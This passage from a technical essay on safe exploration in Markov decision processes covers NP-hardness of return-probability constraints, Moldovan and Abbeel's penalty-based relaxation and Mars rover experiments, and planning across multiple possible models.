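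The argument so far shows that checking a given outbound policy is hard. The theorem is about whether any δ-safe policy exists, and the construction has a gap here. The agent may remain in any state, including $D$, where it is already home whenever it is recalled. Staying there is δ-safe for every δ, so a δ-safe policy always exists, whatever the formula.

To repair this, we can remove the option of staying at $D$. The agent must then move to $S$ first, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, no policy can bring it back. Alternatively, we can let the agent stay at $D$ but put a reward at $S$, and ask whether some δ-safe policy is certain to collect it. The second question is closer to what an explorer needs to know. Both versions are NP-hard by the same argument.

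The other limitation is the safety level. Moldovan and Abbeel write that, if the formula is satisfiable, the outbound policy is $p$-safe "for any $p>0$". This is true for some $p>0$ but not all. In the example above, the formula is satisfiable, but the agent gets home with probability at most 0.5, so the policy is not 0.9-safe. The proof shows that it is hard to tell a return probability of at least $2^{-m}$ from one of zero. With 50 variables, $2^{-m}$ is about $10^{-15}$, which is far too low for a designer to accept when sending out a rover. The proof leaves open whether it is hard to check a level such as 0.9.

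We could raise the level artificially by supposing that a helicopter picks up the agent after the recall with probability 0.9, and that the agent otherwise has to find its own way home. The best return probability is then exactly 0.9 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least $0.9+0.1\times 2^{-m}$ if it is satisfiable. Telling the two cases apart is still NP-hard, but with 50 variables the guaranteed difference is only about $10^{-16}$, so this hardness would not affect a planner that is allowed an error of one millionth.

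In an earlier version of the paper, from a 2011 workshop, Moldovan and Abbeel make a broader claim. They treat being able to return, keeping expected reward above a minimum, and staying within a set of safe states as cases of *policy coupling*. In policy coupling, a single policy has to maximise one expected reward while keeping another above a bound, and the two expectations may be based on different beliefs about the model. They state that this is NP-hard, even if only the transition probabilities are uncertain, by reduction from the Hamiltonian path problem (finding a route through a network that visits every node exactly once), but they do not give the proof. They also state that the problem is tractable "when rewards are known", which contradicts the hardness claim. They presumably meant when transition probabilities are known, because the linear program that follows assumes this.

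Both versions relate the result to *partially observable* MDPs, in which the agent cannot see the whole state. We can treat an unknown model as one of these by making the variables' truth values a part of the state that never changes and that the agent cannot see directly. Similar planning problems for partially observable MDPs were already known to be NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel did not find their result surprising.

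### Hardness at ordinary safety levels

The following construction, derived here rather than taken from Moldovan and Abbeel's paper, shows that the problem is also hard at safety levels a designer might choose. It starts from another standard NP-hard problem, *vertex cover*, which is the problem of deciding whether a network of nodes and links has a set of at most $k$ nodes that touches every link, for a given number $k$.

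Suppose a rover's route home crosses a river repeatedly. There is one bridge for each node of the network and one crossing for each link. At the crossing for the link between nodes $u$ and $v$, the rover must use either bridge $u$ or bridge $v$, so it may use the same bridge for several crossings. One-way roads lead from each crossing to the next and from the last one home. Each bridge is intact with probability $1-e$, independently of the others, and a rover that drives onto a broken bridge is permanently stuck. From home, the rover's only action is to drive to the far end of this route, where it may wait.

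For example, suppose there are four bridges, A to D, each intact with probability 0.95. At the four crossings, the rover can choose between A and B, A and C, A and D, and B and C. Here are three of its 16 possible routes:

| Bridge used at each crossing | Distinct bridges | Probability of getting home |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, D, C | 4 | 0.815 |
| B, C, D, B | 3 | 0.857 |
| A, A, A, B | 2 | 0.903 |

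A route that uses $k$ distinct bridges succeeds with probability $(1-e)^k$. Using a bridge again adds no risk, because a bridge that holds the first time holds every time.

The bridges on any route home form a vertex cover, because the rover uses at least one end of every link. Conversely, given any vertex cover, the rover can make every crossing on a bridge in the cover. If the smallest vertex cover has $c$ nodes, the best return policy therefore succeeds with probability exactly $(1-e)^c$. As in the 3SAT construction, adapting along the way does not help, since a rover that is still moving has only seen bridges hold. Every way of getting home includes all the crossings, so no outbound policy is safer than driving to the far end and waiting there for the recall. A δ-safe policy therefore exists if and only if that one is δ-safe.

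It remains to choose $e$. For a given δ and $k$, we need

$$(1-e)^k\ \ge\ \delta\ >\ (1-e)^{k+1}.$$

Then a δ-safe policy exists if and only if the network has a vertex cover with at most $k$ nodes. For $\delta=0.9$ and $k=10$, we can take $e=0.01$, because $0.99^{10}\approx 0.904$ and $0.99^{11}\approx 0.895$. A suitable $e$ exists for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, and its number of digits grows only with the logarithm of $k$, so the translation is fast. At δ = 1 the argument fails, because the rover is not allowed to use any bridge that could be broken.

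The difference between safe and unsafe is also much larger than in the 3SAT proof. With ten bridges it is about 0.009, and it shrinks only in proportion to $1/k$. A simple known method approximates the smallest vertex cover. It repeatedly picks a link with neither end in the set and adds both ends, until the set touches every link. Any vertex cover must contain at least one end of each link picked, so this set is at most twice as large as the smallest one. For the rover, doubling the number of bridges squares the probability of success. If the best return policy gets it home with probability 0.9, this method finds one that succeeds with probability at least 0.81.

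A fast planner may not be able to do much better than that on every network. Many complexity theorists use an unproved assumption called the *unique games conjecture*. If it is true, guaranteeing any fixed factor below two for vertex cover is NP-hard. It would then also be NP-hard to tell a network in which the rover can get home with probability 0.9 from one in which its best chance is 0.82. An error of that size matters when deciding whether to send the rover out.

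### One unknown fact behind many moves

If no bridge served more than one crossing, the choice at one crossing would not affect the risk at any other, and the rover could take the more reliable bridge each time. Planning would be easy even on a map with many branching roads, because the probability of getting home would be the product of the probabilities that each bridge on the route holds. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so if we assign a length of $-\log q$ to each bridge that holds with probability $q$, the most reliable route is the shortest one.

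Researchers in communication networks have found the same divide. Zhang and Modiano (2017) point out in *Robust Routing in Interdependent Networks* that the most reliable path is a shortest path if links or nodes fail independently, but that with correlated failures it is difficult in general to find a path with any performance guarantee. They study networks whose nodes depend on supplies from a second network, as routers depend on electric power. If every node on a path has exactly one supply, and the path relies on $r$ different supplies that each fail with probability $p$, then the path fails with probability $1-(1-p)^r$. This is the bridge formula, with supplies in place of bridges. In a related model, links that share a risk have the same colour. *Optimization Problems in Correlated Networks* (2015) cites a proof that finding the path with the fewest colours is NP-hard.

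The average model treats every crossing as if it had a new bridge. In the four-bridge example, it therefore gives all 16 routes the same probability of success, $0.95^4\approx 0.815$, and doesn't distinguish the route that succeeds with probability 0.903. The average model was too optimistic in the locked-door example, but here it is too pessimistic about every route that uses a bridge twice. The definition that allows a separate return policy for each model is again too optimistic for a rover that has to commit to a route in advance. It gives a probability of 0.990, because a rover that knew the condition of every bridge would get home unless both bridges at one of the crossings were broken.

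How hard it is to evaluate a single return policy depends on the form of the belief. In the bridge example, we only have to count the bridges. But suppose each crossing holds as long as at least one of its two cables does, and crossings may share cables. Zhang and Modiano prove that computing the exact failure probability of a given path is then #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. The problem of deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists may therefore not be in NP, because even a given return policy can be hard to verify exactly.

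In practice, an estimate is often good enough. Zhang and Modiano give a sampling method that estimates the failure probability to within any chosen percentage, with high confidence, in polynomial time. If a small absolute error is acceptable, a planner can estimate the probability of getting home by repeatedly drawing a model from the belief and following the return policy in it. By a standard bound, about 18,500 runs give the answer to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, no matter how many models the belief contains. The planner can therefore quickly check whether a given return policy is good enough. But if it has tried several policies and none is good enough, it cannot conclude that no good one exists, because there can be far too many to try. Just 50 crossings with two bridges each allow $2^{50}$ routes.

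In both hardness constructions, the agent learns of a failure only when it is too late to respond. Moldovan and Abbeel define a policy as a set of action probabilities for each state, so a return policy can react to a discovery only if the state records it. Planning for an agent that can look ahead and change course may be harder still. In the Canadian traveller problem, a traveller with a map tries to reach a destination at the lowest expected cost, but learns whether a road is blocked only on reaching one end of it. Fried, Shimony and colleagues (2012), in *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants*, prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Because the best policy may be exponentially long, they also consider the problem of finding only its first move, and prove that this is PSPACE-hard.

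Their proof also relies on shared facts. In its simpler version, the traveller must finally choose between two roads, exactly one of which is open. On the way, it passes side roads that it can see but not use. The side roads form groups, one for each clause of a formula, and the roads within a group are either all open or all blocked. Which final road is open depends on whether the number of open groups is odd or even. A traveller that has seen at least one road from every group knows which final road to take, but if it has missed a group, it can only guess. Fried and colleagues then extend the proof to roads that are blocked independently. In that version, the traveller can see the same road from several places, so a single unknown fact still affects many decisions.

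Moldovan and Abbeel note that most earlier work treated the uncertainty in different states as independent because this makes the computation easier. But a rover that treated every move as a separate unknown would learn nothing about a slope by looking at it from the next square, and would have to drive down to find out whether it could get back up. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore keep the correlated belief and replace the safety condition with a stricter one that a planner can check quickly.

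## A stricter constraint that can be computed, and its test on Mars terrain

Moldovan and Abbeel plan in a single model, the average one, instead of searching for a return policy that works across many models. To account for the uncertainty that averaging removes, they subtract a penalty for every action whose outcome the agent is unsure of. The result is never higher than the true probability of returning, so any policy that meets the new constraint is δ-safe, although some δ-safe policies don't meet it. This makes the new constraint a *conservative relaxation*, one that is easier to compute than the original and strict enough to guarantee it.

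### The penalty for an uncertain action

Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be a transition probability in a model drawn from the belief $\beta$, and let $p(s'\mid s,a)$ be its average over the belief. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

For each possible next state, the formula takes the models that give this state a below-average probability and averages how far below the average they are. The penalty is zero if all models agree about the action, and it becomes more negative the more they disagree.

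In the earlier door example, suppose the door is unlocked with probability $p$ and permanently locked otherwise. In the locked model, the probability of getting through is 0 instead of the average $p$. This model has probability $1-p$, so it contributes $-p(1-p)$ to the penalty for each push. In the unlocked model, which has probability $p$, the probability of being left outside is 0 instead of $1-p$, which contributes another $-p(1-p)$. The total penalty for each push is $-2p(1-p)$, or $-0.5$ if the two models are equally likely.

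Moldovan and Abbeel's second theorem applies when the expected total reward lies between 0 and 1 in every model, for every policy and starting state. The probability of reaching home meets this condition, since it is the expected total of a reward of 1 for arriving. Let $V_P^\pi(s)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in model $P$, and let $r$ be the average reward under the belief. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[V_P^\pi(s)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{p}_{s,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\big(r(S_t,A_t)+\sigma(S_t,A_t)\big)\Big].$$

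The left side is hard to maximise, but the right side is the value of the same policy in one known MDP, which a planner can maximise quickly. The conference version of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper has "max" instead of "min" in the theorem's formula for $\sigma$. This must be a misprint, because "max" would turn the penalty into a bonus, and the algorithm in the same paper has "min".

### Why the result is a lower bound

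The proof starts from a correction that would make the average model exact:

$$\sigma^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,V_P^\pi(s')\Big].$$

Each term is the covariance between the probability of moving to a state and the value of being there. In the door example, the agent is left outside only in the model where standing outside is worthless. The average model loses this connection, so an agent that keeps pushing appears certain to get through.

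To see that the correction is exact, we can write the average of a product as $\mathbb{E}[PV]=p\,\mathbb{E}[V]+\mathbb{E}[(P-p)V]$. Applied to the value equation, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[V_P^\pi(s)\big]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(r(s,a)+\sigma^\pi(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[V_P^\pi(s')\big]\Big).$$

This is the value equation of the average model with rewards $r+\sigma^\pi$. The difference between the two values satisfies the value equation of an MDP with no rewards, so it is zero.

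A planner can't use the exact correction $\sigma^\pi$ directly, because it depends on the value in every model of a policy the planner hasn't chosen yet. But all values lie between 0 and 1, so the correction is lowest when states that are less likely than average have value 1 and those that are more likely have value 0. Substituting these values gives $\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ is never larger than $\sigma^\pi$, using $\sigma$ instead can only lower the total.

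The penalty depends only on how uncertain each action is by itself. It leaves out whether two actions depend on the same unknown fact, which is the information that made the problem hard. In the 3SAT construction, each literal is true with probability 0.5, so in the average model the agent needs an expected two attempts to leave a literal's state. Each attempt adds a penalty of 0.5, so the expected penalty for one literal is 1, which cancels the whole probability of getting home. The best lower bound is therefore 0 for every formula, satisfiable or not.

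### Ten crossings of one bridge

The following calculation, which is not in Moldovan and Abbeel's paper, applies their formula to a variant of the bridge example. A rover's only route home crosses the same bridge ten times. The bridge is broken with probability $e=0.01$, in which case every attempt to cross fails and leaves the rover where it is. The rover gets home whenever the bridge is intact, so the true probability is 0.99. The lower bound comes out as follows:

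1. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99 in the average model, so its penalty is $2\times 0.99\times 0.01=0.0198$.
2. In the average model, the attempts are independent, so a crossing takes $1/0.99$ attempts on average.
3. The expected penalty for one crossing is therefore $0.0198/0.99=0.02$.
4. The rover always gets home eventually in the average model, which earns the reward of 1. Ten crossings leave $1-10\times 0.02=0.80$.

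The bound would be the same if each crossing had its own bridge:

| Crossings | Lower bound | True probability, one shared bridge | True probability, separate bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.904 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.605 |

With ten crossings of a shared bridge, the bound puts the risk at 0.20 instead of 0.01. The exact correction is zero for the first nine crossings, because in any given model the rover has the same chance of getting home from either bank. Only the tenth crossing changes that chance, and the exact correction there is 0.01. The penalty $\sigma$ is 0.02 at every crossing, which adds up to 0.20 over all ten.

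The loss is even greater if the rover falls into the river when a bridge is broken. In the average model, the rover then has a 0.01 probability of being lost at each crossing, on top of the penalties, and the bound falls to about 0.72.

Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with one uncertain move. The agent can go east, but its way back is blocked for one of the five possible heights of an unseen square. The true probability of return is 0.8, while the bound is $1-2\times 0.2=0.6$. An agent with a safety level of 0.6 or lower goes east, where there is much more to discover, but one that requires certainty does not. They remark that their correction is twice as large as it needs to be in this kind of environment. That factor of two applies to a single uncertain move. When a route depends on the same fact several times, the excess grows with the number of times.

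Testing the return policy on models drawn from the belief could recover some of this loss. On the ten-crossing route, this test would give about 0.99 and show that the bound of 0.80 is too strict. However, if two routes are equally long, the relaxed problem gives the planner no reason to propose the one that reuses a bridge.

In the 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel describe another method, which keeps the exact correction. It computes the correction for the current policy from sampled models, solves a linear program to find a better policy, and repeats. Without restrictions, the method can switch back and forth among policies that may be arbitrarily bad. Limiting the change in each round prevents this, but the method then reaches only a local optimum, and the number of rounds it takes is hard to control. The 2012 algorithm avoids this iteration by using the fixed penalty.

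### Planning the return, then the exploration

The algorithm applies the theorem twice, because the uncertain model affects both the journey out and the journey back. It first computes a return policy. Let $v(s)$ be the best lower bound on the probability of getting home from state $s$. Then $v(s_0)=1$ at home, and elsewhere

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big(\sigma(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big).$$

This is an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for arriving home and a penalty for each uncertain action on the way. A single policy achieves the best value from every state.

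The algorithm then chooses the outbound policy $\pi_o$ by solving

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \mathbb{E}^{\gamma p}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\big(r(S_t,A_t)+\xi(S_t,A_t)\big)\Big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathbb{E}^{\gamma p}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\big((1-\gamma)\,v(S_t)+\gamma\,\sigma(S_t,A_t)\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \delta .
\end{aligned}$$

The *exploration bonus* $\xi$ is an extra reward for actions that the agent learns from. The superscript $\gamma p$ means the run follows the average model and continues after each step with probability $\gamma$. Since the recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, the first term of the constraint averages the chance of return over the possible recall times. The second term is the penalty for uncertain actions on the way out.

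The planner can solve the two problems one after the other because the return policy affects only $v$, and a higher $v$ in any state makes the constraint easier to meet. The second problem is a constrained MDP with a single limit, so the linear program over occupancy measures solves it. For 5,000 squares with eight moves each, the program has about 40,000 variables.

The constraint can rule out harmless attempts too. If a rover tries to climb a slope and fails, it may stay where it was, but the penalty on the outbound journey is the same as if failure were fatal. In Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, this matters less for the next move because the agent can see the exact heights of all neighbouring squares, but the constraint still restricts plans that go beyond those squares.

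After each step, the agent updates its belief with what it has observed, recomputes the penalties and bonuses, and solves both problems again. It stops when there is nothing left to explore. The correlations between states matter at this point, even though the penalty leaves them out. Crossing the bridge once shows that it is intact, which removes the penalty from the other nine crossings and raises the bound to 1. But the rover has to set out before it can learn this, and the original plan doesn't factor in what the rover might learn on the way. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, the agent at first rejects a move south-east because it knows of no way back, then accepts it after seeing more of the map.

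The best policy for a constrained MDP usually randomises. Moldovan and Abbeel found that following such a policy sometimes led to random walks that explored inefficiently. Their agent therefore picks the action with the best safety value among those the policy would take with positive probability. This choice is at least as safe as the random one, since the best of several values is at least their average.

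It may reduce exploration, however. Suppose that $\delta=0.9$ and that the bridge route starts at a valuable site from which the bound on getting home is 0.80. The best randomised policy may then be to wait at home with some probability and drive to the site otherwise. The agent chooses to wait because that is safer. If it learns nothing, it makes the same plan at the next step and never leaves.

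In the printed algorithm, the agent's current state also becomes its new home each time it replans. This is harmless at $\delta=1$, because an agent that can certainly undo each step can undo the whole journey. At lower levels, the guarantee applies to each plan but not to a long expedition, because the risks of successive plans can add up. For example, at $\delta=0.98$, if ten plans in a row each carried an independent risk of 0.02, the chance of being able to return through all ten would be $0.98^{10}$, or about 0.82.

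Moldovan and Abbeel accept that their agent may explore less than the best δ-safe policy would. They point out that exploration bonuses are also approximations to NP-hard problems, so earlier methods had already given up optimality. A designer can also use the framework to require the agent to return home within a fixed number of steps, and can impose several requirements at once, each with its own safety level.

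### Random grid worlds

The first experiment uses the grid world in which the agent can climb at most one level at a time. Moldovan and Abbeel generated random grids and turned a varying fraction of the squares into walls, which changed how easily an agent could get trapped. They ran 1,000 trials on grids of 10 by 10 squares, 500 on 20 by 20, 100 on 30 by 30 and 20 on 40 by 40, all with a discount factor of 0.99.

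They compared their safe agent with three others that had no safety constraint. One used R-max, a standard exploration algorithm that gives the largest possible bonus to every move the agent does not yet know well. Another used Near-Bayesian exploration, which behaves identically to R-max here because visiting a square reveals everything about the moves out of it. The third used an adapted R-max, with a bonus proportional to the number of unseen squares a move would reveal. The safe agent used the same bonus, so comparing it with the third agent isolates the effect of the constraint.

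The measure was the fraction of the grid that each agent uncovered, reported as a median and quartiles. The safety constraint increased this fraction, because an unconstrained agent heads wherever it expects to gain the most information and may fall into a pit with most of the map still unseen. The standard guarantees for such agents do not apply here, because the grids are not ergodic. The result for the largest grids is less certain, since it comes from only 20 runs.

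### A square kilometre or two of Mars

The second experiment simulated a rover on an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km, at latitude −30.6 and longitude 202.2 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel divided the area into a 50 by 100 grid of 20-metre squares. The rover could move to a neighbouring square if the slope was between 45 degrees down and 5 degrees up.

The rover's initial belief came from HiRISE, a camera in orbit around Mars, whose terrain maps have one height per metre and are accurate to about 25 cm. The belief treated the height of each square as an independent Gaussian variable, with a mean taken from a smoothed version of the map and a larger variance where the ground was rougher. The rover could measure heights from a distance, with an error whose standard deviation was about 1 mm per metre of distance. The exploration bonus was larger for places from which the rover could measure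 uncertain heights at close range.

Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The discount factor was 0.999, so a plan allowed for a recall after 1,000 steps on average. Moldovan and Abbeel measured progress by how much the rover reduced the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its belief about the heights.

| Safety constraint | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
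| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| δ = 0.98, average model without penalty | about as poor as with no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| None | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even at the strictest level tested, the safe rover learned 2.4 times as much, and at a level of 0.70 it learned 11 times as much. Relaxing the requirement therefore helped as long as some requirement remained. A level of 1 was impossible, because under a Gaussian belief every slope has some chance of being too steep.

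The fourth row shows why the penalty matters. In the average model, a slope that may be too steep looks like one the rover can climb if it keeps trying, just as the locked door seemed to open eventually. Requiring a probability of 0.98 in that model therefore gives little protection, and the rover explored as badly as it did without any constraint. Adding the penalty made the constraint effective but more than doubled the planning time.

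The entropy figures measure how much the rover learned, not how often it could return. Moldovan and Abbeel give one figure for each level and don't report the spread over repeated runs or the number of runs in which the rover got trapped. The experiment therefore supports the claim that safe exploration is more productive on this terrain, but it does not test whether the rover could return as often as δ requires, so that claim relies on the theorem.

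The theorem assumes that the belief is correct. In the simulation, the HiRISE data supplied both the terrain and the rover's expectations, and the rover knew exactly which slopes it could climb. On Mars, loose sand might stop it on a slope of 4 degrees. The penalty accounts for uncertainty included in the belief, but not for errors in the belief. For instance, if a rover has to cross a bridge once and believes that it is broken with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.98. But if one in ten such bridges is broken, the rover gets home with probability 0.90.

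Moldovan and Abbeel describe their algorithm as almost as efficient as planning in a known MDP. The constrained planner took roughly three to seven times as long per step as the unconstrained one. At the average time per step for the 0.98 level, planning all 15,000 steps would take about 24 hours, compared with 7 hours without a constraint. This is fast enough for a rover that needs about 16 minutes to drive 20 metres, although its onboard computer may be much slower than the one used in the tests. In 2011, Moldovan and Abbeel expected that an efficient implementation could handle grids of 10,000 states or more, twice the size of the Mars grid.

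The running time is a more serious problem for a robot that has to react within a fraction of a second. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which introduced the later SafeMDP method, objects that solving a large linear program at every step is demanding even for small state spaces. More recent methods often make the problem easier by assuming more knowledge. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) also uses Martian terrain data, but its agent knows in advance where each action leads and has to learn only which places are safe and how rewarding they are. It can check for a way back by following known moves, so it doesn't need a return policy that works across many possible models.

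## One policy for several possible models

The beliefs in Moldovan and Abbeel's hardness proof cover exponentially many models. A designer may have only a short list, such as one model for firm ground and one for loose sand, and want a policy that is safe in both. A list like this, without probabilities, is called an ambiguity set. The planner can check a given policy quickly by evaluating it in each model and taking the worst result. But finding the best policy by this measure is NP-hard even with only two models.

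### Two models and a list of weights

Li (2025) proves this in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* by reduction from *Partition*, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In the reduction, the agent chooses left or right once for each number, or weight, $w_t$. In the first model, going left has cost $w_t$ and going right has cost 0. The second model swaps these costs. In both models, either choice leads to the next decision.

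A deterministic policy therefore divides the weights into two groups. The agent pays for the "left" group if the first model is true and for the "right" group if the second is true, so its worst-case cost is the larger of the two sums. With weights 1, 2 and 3, there are four ways to divide them, up to swapping the groups:

| One group | Other group | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 6 |
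| 2, 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 3 |

The lowest worst-case cost is 3, half the total, because these weights split evenly. In general, a deterministic policy can achieve a worst-case cost of half the total if and only if an even split exists. If the costs represent damage and the designer sets the limit at half the total, deciding whether a safe policy exists is as hard as Partition.

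This construction does not work if the agent may randomise. An agent that goes left with probability 0.5 at every decision has an expected cost of half the total in both models. For example, the weights 1, 2 and 4 have no even split, and the worst-case expected cost is 3.5 with randomising but 4 with the best deterministic policy. Because randomising achieves half the total whether or not an even split exists, the agent's cost can't be used to determine whether there is one.

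Li's second construction penalises randomising. "Left" is now the wrong direction in the first model and "right" is the wrong direction in the second. An agent that goes the wrong way pays $w_t$ and has to choose a direction again, and if it goes the wrong way a second time it pays 1 more. Let $a_t$ be the probability of going left at the first choice for weight $t$, and $b_t$ the probability of going left at the second. The expected costs in the two models are

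$$V_1=\sum_t a_t(w_t+b_t),\qquad V_2=\sum_t(1-a_t)(w_t+1-b_t),$$

and their sum is

$$V_1+V_2=\sum_t w_t+\sum_t\big[a_tb_t+(1-a_t)(1-b_t)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is zero only if the agent always goes left and then right, or always right and then left. Any other policy makes the two costs add up to more than the total weight, so at least one of them exceeds half the total. To keep the worst-case cost to half the total, the agent must therefore choose deterministically and split the weights evenly. With weights 1, 2 and 3, the policy that tosses a coin at every choice now has a worst-case cost of 3.75, while the best policy still costs 3. Finding the best policy is thus NP-hard even if the agent may randomise.

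Both proofs work only if the agent has no memory. An agent that remembers its first decision and sees whether it incurred a cost can then identify the true model and avoid all later costs. With the weights in the order 1, 2, 3, its total cost is at most 1. Li considers only memoryless policies.

The proofs also depend on weights with many digits. If the weights are small, a program can solve Partition quickly by listing every sum that a group of weights can have. Fifty weights of at most 100 each form about $10^{15}$ groups but at most 5,001 different sums. In these two constructions, if slightly rounded costs are acceptable, a planner could therefore find a nearly optimal policy quickly.

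### A policy that no small change improves

Planners often use *gradient methods*, which change the action probabilities in small steps that improve the result. Li notes that with a single known model and randomised policies, such a method can't get stuck at a poor policy, because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by a small change. Li gives a small example with two models in which the method can get stuck.

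The agent first picks a row of the table below, then a column. The number in that cell is the agent's cost, and a negative cost is a gain.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | 0 |
| Second row | −1 | 1 |

In the first model, the agent picks a row and then chooses a column from the state for that row. In the second model, it chooses the column from the other row's state, but its reward still depends on the row it picked. An agent that always picks the second row and the first column gets a reward of 1 in both models, the best possible result, while one that always picks the first row and the second column gets 0 in both.

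Let $x$ be the probability of picking the second row. If the agent chooses the best columns for that $x$, its worst-case cost is the smaller of $x$ and $1-2x$. This is 0 at $x=0$, rises to 1/3 at $x=1/3$, and then falls to −1 at $x=1$. A gradient method that starts near $x=0$ moves to $x=0$ and stops there, because every small change raises the cost. To reach the best policy, at $x=1$, it would have to pass through worse ones.

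The trap arises because the worst model can change as the policy changes. Li shows that if every policy has a single worst model on a finite list, then the same model is worst for all policies, and the planner can ignore the others. Requiring a unique worst model would therefore guarantee that gradient methods work, but it would also remove the uncertainty that made the problem interesting. We can't infer from the example how often such traps occur in practice. It is also tiny, and a planner could solve it by trying several starting points.

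### Ruling out models along the way

An agent with memory can do better by using what it sees to rule out models. Chatterjee and colleagues study such agents in *multiple-environment MDPs*, which are lists of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. They ask, among other things, whether some policy is certain to avoid all bad states in every model on the list.

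For example, suppose a rover must leave its camp before a flood. It can take a north track or a south track, each with one bridge. Exactly one bridge is down, which gives two possible models, and the rover is lost if it drives onto that bridge. It can also climb to a lookout first and see which bridge is down. Neither track is safe in both models, but the rover has a policy that is safe in both, which is to climb to the lookout and then take the track with the intact bridge.

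Chatterjee and colleagues find such policies by recursion:

1. Find every transition that is possible in some of the models but not in all of them. An agent that observes it can rule out the models in which it is impossible.
2. For each of these transitions, ask whether the agent could stay safe from the new state if only the remaining models were possible. This is the same problem with a shorter list, so run the whole procedure on it. Mark the transition as safe or unsafe accordingly.
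3. Merge the models into one MDP, in which a transition is possible if any model allows it. Treat each transition marked unsafe as leading to a bad state and each one marked safe as leading to a state where nothing can go wrong.
4. Run the deletion procedure for a known model on the merged MDP.

In the example, seeing which bridge is down leaves only one possible model, and in that model the track to the other bridge is safe. The procedure therefore marks both transitions to the lookout as safe. From the camp, each track leads onto a broken bridge in one of the models, so step 4 deletes both tracks and leaves only the climb.

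Merging the models in step 3 is exact because, until the agent has ruled something out, it has to guard against everything that any model allows. As with a single known model, the probabilities of the possible transitions don't matter, so two models with the same possible transitions count as one.

Each recursive call has a shorter list than the one before, so the recursion depth is at most the number of models. The procedure therefore needs only polynomial memory, and the problem is in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete if the list can be arbitrarily long. The procedure may have to consider every subset of the list, and a policy may need separate instructions for each subset. There are at most eight subsets with three models and about a billion with 30. For a fixed number of models, the running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions.

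The problem becomes harder when the agent may accept some risk. Whether a policy can succeed with probability at least 0.9, say, in every model depends on the exact probabilities, and the agent may have to randomise. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a result that this question is NP-hard for two models, even for policies with memory. So although memory makes Li's constructions easy, it doesn't make two-model planning easy in general. The question remains NP-hard even if the planner may give either answer when the best achievable probability is only slightly below the threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm for any number of models, but the memory it uses can grow doubly exponentially.

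In some problems, an agent can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it wants, but never to exactly 1. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a deck of cards in which one unknown card occurs twice. The agent may draw a card, put it back and reshuffle as often as it likes before it guesses the duplicate. No single draw rules out any card, but the more the agent draws, the more likely it is that the most frequent card is the duplicate. They prove that deciding whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 is no harder, in terms of complexity class, than deciding whether it can surely stay safe.

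In a partially observable MDP, the hidden part of the state can change during the run, so what the agent has learned may become outdated. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, points out that an agent facing a list of models never loses information in this way, because a model it has ruled out stays ruled out. The difference has a large effect on complexity:

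| Question | One known model | Fixed number of models | Any number of models | Partially observable MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent surely stay safe? | polynomial | polynomial | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1? | polynomial | polynomial | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Can it reach a goal with a given probability, within a tolerance? | polynomial | NP-hard for two models | solvable, in doubly exponential memory | undecidable |

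EXPTIME-complete problems require exponential time in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP. For an undecidable problem, no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs.

Suilen calls multiple-environment MDPs a special case of partially observable MDPs, but Chatterjee and colleagues say they are not. They disagree because they treat the choice of model differently. Suilen's description fits if the agent has a belief over the models, because the true model is then a hidden part of the state. If the policy has to work in the worst model, the agent may need to randomise, which it never needs to do in a partially observable MDP. Both views give the same answer about whether a policy succeeds with probability 1, because a policy that does so on average over a belief must also do so in every model to which the belief gives positive probability.

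### Minimising regret

Worst-case performance can be a poor guide if one model is bad whatever the agent does. If a rover is likely to be lost in a sandstorm under any policy, designing the plan around the sandstorm helps little. The *regret* of a policy in a model is the best value that any policy achieves in that model minus the policy's own value. If the value is the probability of staying safe, the regret is the part of the risk that an agent that knew the model could have avoided.

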